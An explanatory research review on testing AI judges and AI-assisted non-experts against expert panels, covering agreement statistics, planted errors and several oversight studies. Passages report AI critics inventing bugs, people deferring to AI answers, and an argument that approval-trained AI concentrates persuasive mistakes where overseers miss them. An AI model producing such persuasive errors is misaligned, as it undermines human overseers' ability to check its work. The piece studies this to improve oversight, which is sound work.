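AI judges can also agree on which system is better but differ greatly on how good it is. In the code-review benchmark, all three judges found that four reviewing models caught more known bugs when they critiqued and revised their own comments. But GPT-5.4 always rated the largest share of comments useful, and DeepSeek V4 Flash always rated the smallest.

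An AI judge's verdicts can change when researchers reword its instructions. GPT-5.4 rated 99.1% of one system's comments useful under the standard instructions and 35.4% under instructions meant to be more lenient. A test of an AI judge therefore applies only to the model and instructions tested, and researchers should repeat it if either changes.

### Is there a better test?

Defenders of agreement tests can reply that no better test exists for open-ended work. Omar and colleagues argue that human judgment defines the correct label for a response's quality. Even a good human judge would not match the majority every time, so comparing the AI with a person who faces the same disagreement at least makes its score interpretable.

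The researchers also have some evidence that their test identifies accurate judges. One of their datasets, CIFAR-10H, has an answer key. It consists of small photographs of things such as animals and vehicles, which people labeled correctly 94% of the time on average. They tried 45 combinations of a model and a prompting method. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

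This result is encouraging, but people agreed very closely about these photographs, with an alpha of 0.88. Experts comparing research reports agree much less, and they may share preferences that have nothing to do with quality. The result therefore provides little evidence about how well the test works on reports or stories.

The reply is strongest when there is nothing else to check, which happens less often than it may seem. Researchers can also test whether a judge notices an error they planted in a report or a known bug in a program.

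The code-review benchmark shows why such checks are worth adding. On average, the three AI judges rated 78% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but the tool found only about 8% of the known bugs. Its other comments may well have been helpful, but a team that relied on the usefulness ratings alone would not have learned that the tool missed most of the bugs that later needed fixing.

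## What AI-assisted non-experts can be shown to achieve

A non-expert who judges work with an AI's help may adopt the AI's mistakes, so testing her raises the same problems as testing an AI judge. Researchers also want to know how much the help improved her judgment, which they can't measure with a single score.

### Four claims and the evidence each needs

A report that AI help "works" could mean any of four things. The weakest is that non-experts judge better with help than without it. To test this, researchers randomly assign non-experts to judge with or without help and score both groups against the same reference standard. A single expert's judgments can serve as that standard, as long as the expert's mistakes don't favor either group.

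A stronger claim is that assisted non-experts judge as well as a typical expert. Testing this requires at least two experts per item, so that researchers can score both the non-expert and one expert against the other expert's verdict. Researchers should also decide beforehand how far non-experts can fall short and still count as equal.

To claim that assisted non-experts are better than a typical expert, researchers need the same comparison and a lead too large to be luck. They also need some reason to think the non-experts aren't just repeating mistakes common among experts.

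The strongest claim is that assisted non-experts outperform the expert panel. Researchers can't show this by scoring the non-experts against the panel's own verdicts, because every disagreement with the panel counts as a non-expert error. They need a second panel or evidence that doesn't depend on expert opinion.

The table shows the results we would expect if each claim were true, assuming that experts agree on 71% of comparisons and that everyone's mistakes are independent. These assumptions imply that each expert is right 82% of the time.

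| Claim | Expected result at 71% agreement |
|---|---|
| Help improves non-experts | A true gain of 10 points appears as 6.5 against one expert, or 8.4 against a majority of three |
| They equal a typical expert | They match single experts 71% of the time |
| They beat a typical expert | They match single experts more than 71% of the time (a perfect judge would reach 82%) |
| They beat a panel of three | They match a second panel of three more than 85% of the time (a perfect judge would reach 92%) |

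To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain from 60% to 70%, a study would need about 350 judgments in each group if the answer key were perfect, 520 if it came from the majority view of three experts, and 900 if it came from one expert.

Now suppose assisted non-experts match single experts 78% of the time, seven points more often than experts match each other. Their implied accuracy is

0.5 + (0.78 − 0.5)/0.65 ≈ 0.93

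or 93%, compared with the experts' 82%. The score also rules out the possibility that all the disagreement comes from toss-ups, which would limit expected scores to 71%. But the 93% depends on independent mistakes, which the agreement rates can't confirm.

### A certificate for beating the average expert

Xu, Walder and Xu offer a way to support the third claim without assuming that all mistakes are independent. Their procedure combines the upper bound on experts' accuracy with a lower bound on the judge's:

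1. Use the experts' agreement rate to calculate the highest average accuracy they could have. This is the bar.
2. Measure how often the judge matches the experts' combined verdict. The judge's true accuracy is at least this high, provided that whenever the combined verdict is wrong, the judge is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one.
3. If the judge's score is above the bar, calculate how confident one can be that the lead isn't due to luck.

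At 71% agreement, the bar for a large pool of experts is 84%. Even a perfect judge can't expect to reach that if a single expert does the marking. The strict version of the bound sets a higher bar for small panels.

| Experts on the panel | Strict bar | Perfect judge's expected score | True accuracy needed to reach the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 88% | 96% | 91% |
| 7 | 87% | 98% | 88% |

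The last two columns assume independent mistakes. The non-experts with an implied accuracy of 93% would score about 86% against a panel of three and miss the bar, although they are much better than the experts. Against a panel of five, they would score about 90% and clear it by only two points. By the paper's formula, it would take about 11,000 comparisons to be 95% confident of that lead. With seven experts, about 2,100 comparisons would be enough, but they would still require nearly 15,000 expert verdicts.

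The paper's examples show how much data the method needs. One AI model matched the reference standard on 97.1% of 1,821 sentences labeled as positive or negative, above the less strict bar of 93.9%, but the calculated confidence that it beat the average person was only 62%. The certificate is more practical for short labeling tasks, where many people can judge thousands of items, than for research reports that take an hour each.

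We learn little about a judge who fails to earn the certificate, and earning it is good evidence only if the condition in step 2 holds. When the choice is between two reports, that condition requires the judge to be right in at least half of the cases where the panel is wrong. A non-expert who is convinced by the same bad arguments as the experts would not meet it.

### Early experiments with AI criticism

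Two early OpenAI studies got different results depending on the reference standard. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked labelers to find flaws in summaries, alone or with up to eight criticisms from an AI model. The labelers criticized 54% of AI-written summaries without help and 78% with it. That alone doesn't show that their judgment improved, since people who see more criticisms may accept more of them.

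The researchers therefore also used summaries in which a writer deliberately hid a flaw. Labelers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged about the same share of all criticisms valid in both groups (71% with help and 73% without), so the help did not just make labelers less selective. This is fairly good evidence for the first claim, at least for deliberately planted flaws.

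An earlier attempt by Saunders and colleagues used a panel instead. They tried to show that criticisms helped one person compare summaries more accurately, treating the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Human-written criticisms produced a statistically significant improvement. AI-written ones produced a small improvement that could have been due to chance, and the researchers dropped the design because detecting any effect took too much labeling. The AI's criticisms may have been less useful, or too many of the pairs may have been too close to call for the panel's verdicts to reveal the benefit.

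McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues studied reviews of AI-written code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, so this was a test of assisted professionals. When the contractors started from an AI's draft, their reviews covered more of the serious problems than when they worked unaided, but also included more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The AI's own reviews had even more of these false and trivial complaints.

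These results depended on other contractors' ratings of the reviews. The raters agreed much more about whether a review mentioned a specified bug than about which of two reviews was better. But in a separate experiment, the researchers had an answer key, because one program in each pair passed a set of tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program without running the code, and AI criticisms made no significant difference to their accuracy.

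The two results don't necessarily conflict. The second experiment used difficult competition problems, an early version of the AI critic and only one criticism per program. Still, it suggests that an AI can help people write reviews that their colleagues rate more highly without helping them decide which program works.

### Does the person add anything to the AI?

Non-experts might improve with an AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Experts had verified the correct answers. In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each before and after talking to a language model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting all of the model's answers.

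In the second study, 106 freelancers saw an AI's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of AI-generated questions to investigate. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. The AI's answers were again right 75% of the time. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

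Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the first sandwiching experiment, in which people with a model's help outscored both the model and unaided people. On the factual questions, participants were less likely to answer correctly when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. The researchers suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so it will help less as models improve.

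A much larger study found a similar problem. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. The reference labels came from experts or curated answer keys, and the researchers required at least 90% of them to be correct. If exactly 90% were correct on a yes-or-no question, a true gain of 10 points would appear as about 8.

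Majority verdicts of three unaided people were right 62.5% of the time. With one kind of help, in which the AI offered up to three possible answers with reasons, accuracy was 61.7%. With another, in which the AI divided the task into smaller questions, it was 64.5%. The averages hide a large change in which items people got right:

| Type of help | Accuracy when the AI was wrong: unaided | Accuracy when the AI was wrong: assisted | Change when the AI was right |
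|---|---|---|---|
| Several possible answers | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Assisted people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes, which is a supervisor's main job. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between groups don't prove the help caused the difference. But the pattern fits the earlier results, and a single accuracy figure would not have shown it. The form of help may also matter. Shi and colleagues cite *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which found that people relied on an AI fact-checker more appropriately when they saw its evidence without its verdict.

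### When help changes the reference standard

Experts may also use AI when they produce the reference standard. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten aspects of quality, first alone and then with the option to revise their scores after seeing an AI's scores and comments. Their average error against the researchers' final scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on a five-point scale. But the person who decided those final scores had also read the AI's comments. When the reference standard came only from the experts' original ratings, the improvement shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10.

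The smaller figures aren't necessarily closer to the truth, because the unaided experts had missed things. One video on cell division placed DNA copying in a phase called prophase I, but it happens earlier. The AI identified the mistake, but all 12 experts had initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct. If their original ratings were the reference standard, a non-expert who followed the AI would lose marks for a correct judgment.

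Seeing the AI's scores also raised the experts' agreement, from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues take this as independent evidence that the AI helps experts judge more consistently. But as in the second round of *SummEval*, higher agreement among people who have seen the same scores is weak evidence that they judged better.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a small example of the same effect. Four people who had read the same AI-written critique gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Three of the six pairs of ratings matched, compared with one originally, but nothing shows that 5 was the right score.

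It can be hard to tell whether an AI has informed someone or merely persuaded them. McAleese and colleagues ran their AI critic on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem and another person reviewed the answer with that criticism, 24% of reviewers said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without criticisms, second raters judged only 6% of "flawless" answers that harshly. The comparison is uneven because the 24% figure covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. The critic probably found many real flaws, but it also invented some, and we can't tell from the reviewers' verdicts how often they were misled.

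### When expert judgment is systematically wrong

The deeper objection is that experts may be wrong even without AI influence. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, discusses "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a set of safety tests reveals about how an AI system will behave once people use it.

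One historical example is the ether, the medium through which most 19th-century physicists wrongly believed light traveled. A panel of physicists in 1880 would probably have agreed that it existed. A non-expert with an AI trained on their textbooks would have agreed too, and any test based on the panel's answers would have counted this as success.

AI help could make the problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if developers train an AI on human approval, its remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those people are least likely to notice. The same persuasive mistake could then mislead both the non-expert being tested and the expert whose verdict is used to score her.

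A hypothetical case shows how badly this could distort a score. Suppose that on 40% of comparisons, the worse report is so persuasive that 70% of experts prefer it, and that on the rest, experts are right 89% of the time. Two experts will agree on 71% of all comparisons, but each will be right on only 65%. Suppose also that an AI assistant leads non-experts to prefer these persuasive but worse reports every time, and that they are right on 93% of the other comparisons. They will match single experts 78% of the time, the same score that earlier implied an accuracy of 93%, but their true accuracy will be 56%, lower than the experts'. A judge who was always right would match single experts only 65% of the time.

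Adding more experts to the panel would make the problem worse. Against a very large panel, these non-experts would score about 96%, well above the certificate's threshold of 84%. They would qualify as better than the average expert because they violate the certificate's condition about cases where the panel is wrong.

This example is deliberately extreme, and Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often expert judgment fails in this way. Their objection is weak when an expert can check the source or run the code. They also propose experiments much like sandwiching, which can show whether a method closes the gap between non-experts and experts. But agreement among experts can't show whether the same method would work where experts are also unreliable.

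### Evidence that doesn't depend on agreement

Planted errors give researchers a small amount of ground truth that doesn't depend on a vote, and they show whether people notice when their AI assistant is wrong. In the study of teaching videos, the researchers secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. Experts rejected 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the correct ones. If 5% of an AI's scores were wrong and an expert rejected scores at those rates, about four in five of her rejections would be false alarms.

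Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. In the code study, the inserted bugs were more severe and harder to spot than bugs people had already caught in AI-written code. The critic trained mainly on inserted bugs learned to overlook many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs. Nobody can plant a mistake they don't understand, so a test that uses planted errors can't include the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues most.

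Splitting results by expert agreement makes existing verdicts more useful. If three experts agree at the 71% rate and make independent mistakes, their unanimous verdicts are right 99% of the time, and a true 10-point gain on those comparisons appears as 9.8 points. If they disagree because some comparisons are toss-ups, about a quarter of the unanimous comparisons are toss-ups, and a true 10-point gain on the clear ones appears as 7.4 points, compared with 4.2 points across all comparisons.

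Researchers should also report assisted non-experts' results separately for items on which the AI contradicts a unanimous expert panel. If non-experts follow the AI on those items as often as on others, they are adding little supervision. But this comparison can't reveal a mistake that the whole panel shares.

Breaking a task into checkable sub-questions makes evaluation depend less on overall impressions. A non-expert may not be able to say which of two medical reports is better, but she can check whether a cited trial had 200 patients. Researchers can score that answer without asking experts to vote. Some sub-questions, such as how relevant the trial is to the report's conclusion, will still require judgment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that breaking a task down is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. They also warn against counting related answers as separate evidence,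 since ten studies that share a false assumption can all be wrong.

The experiments so far suggest that people have to do the checking themselves. In the second confirmation-bias study, the list of research questions didn't improve accuracy, although experts thought some of them would have helped people catch the AI's errors. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the AI had already filled in 96% of the sub-answers on one set of questions about different cultures, so people mostly reviewed its work.

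*Later outcomes* come closest to testing the fourth claim, because they can show that a whole panel was wrong. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people have solved since the AI's training data ended. Non-experts could judge competing answers with the AI's help, experts could judge them independently, and researchers could score both groups against the solution. The experts must not know the solution either, which may be hard to arrange once it is published.

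Outcomes take time and can be ambiguous. Citations, for example, reflect a paper's influence as well as its quality. Solved problems may also be unusually easy to judge, since people did eventually settle them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a wrong answer about whether an advanced AI system is safe to release may become apparent only after the system is in use.
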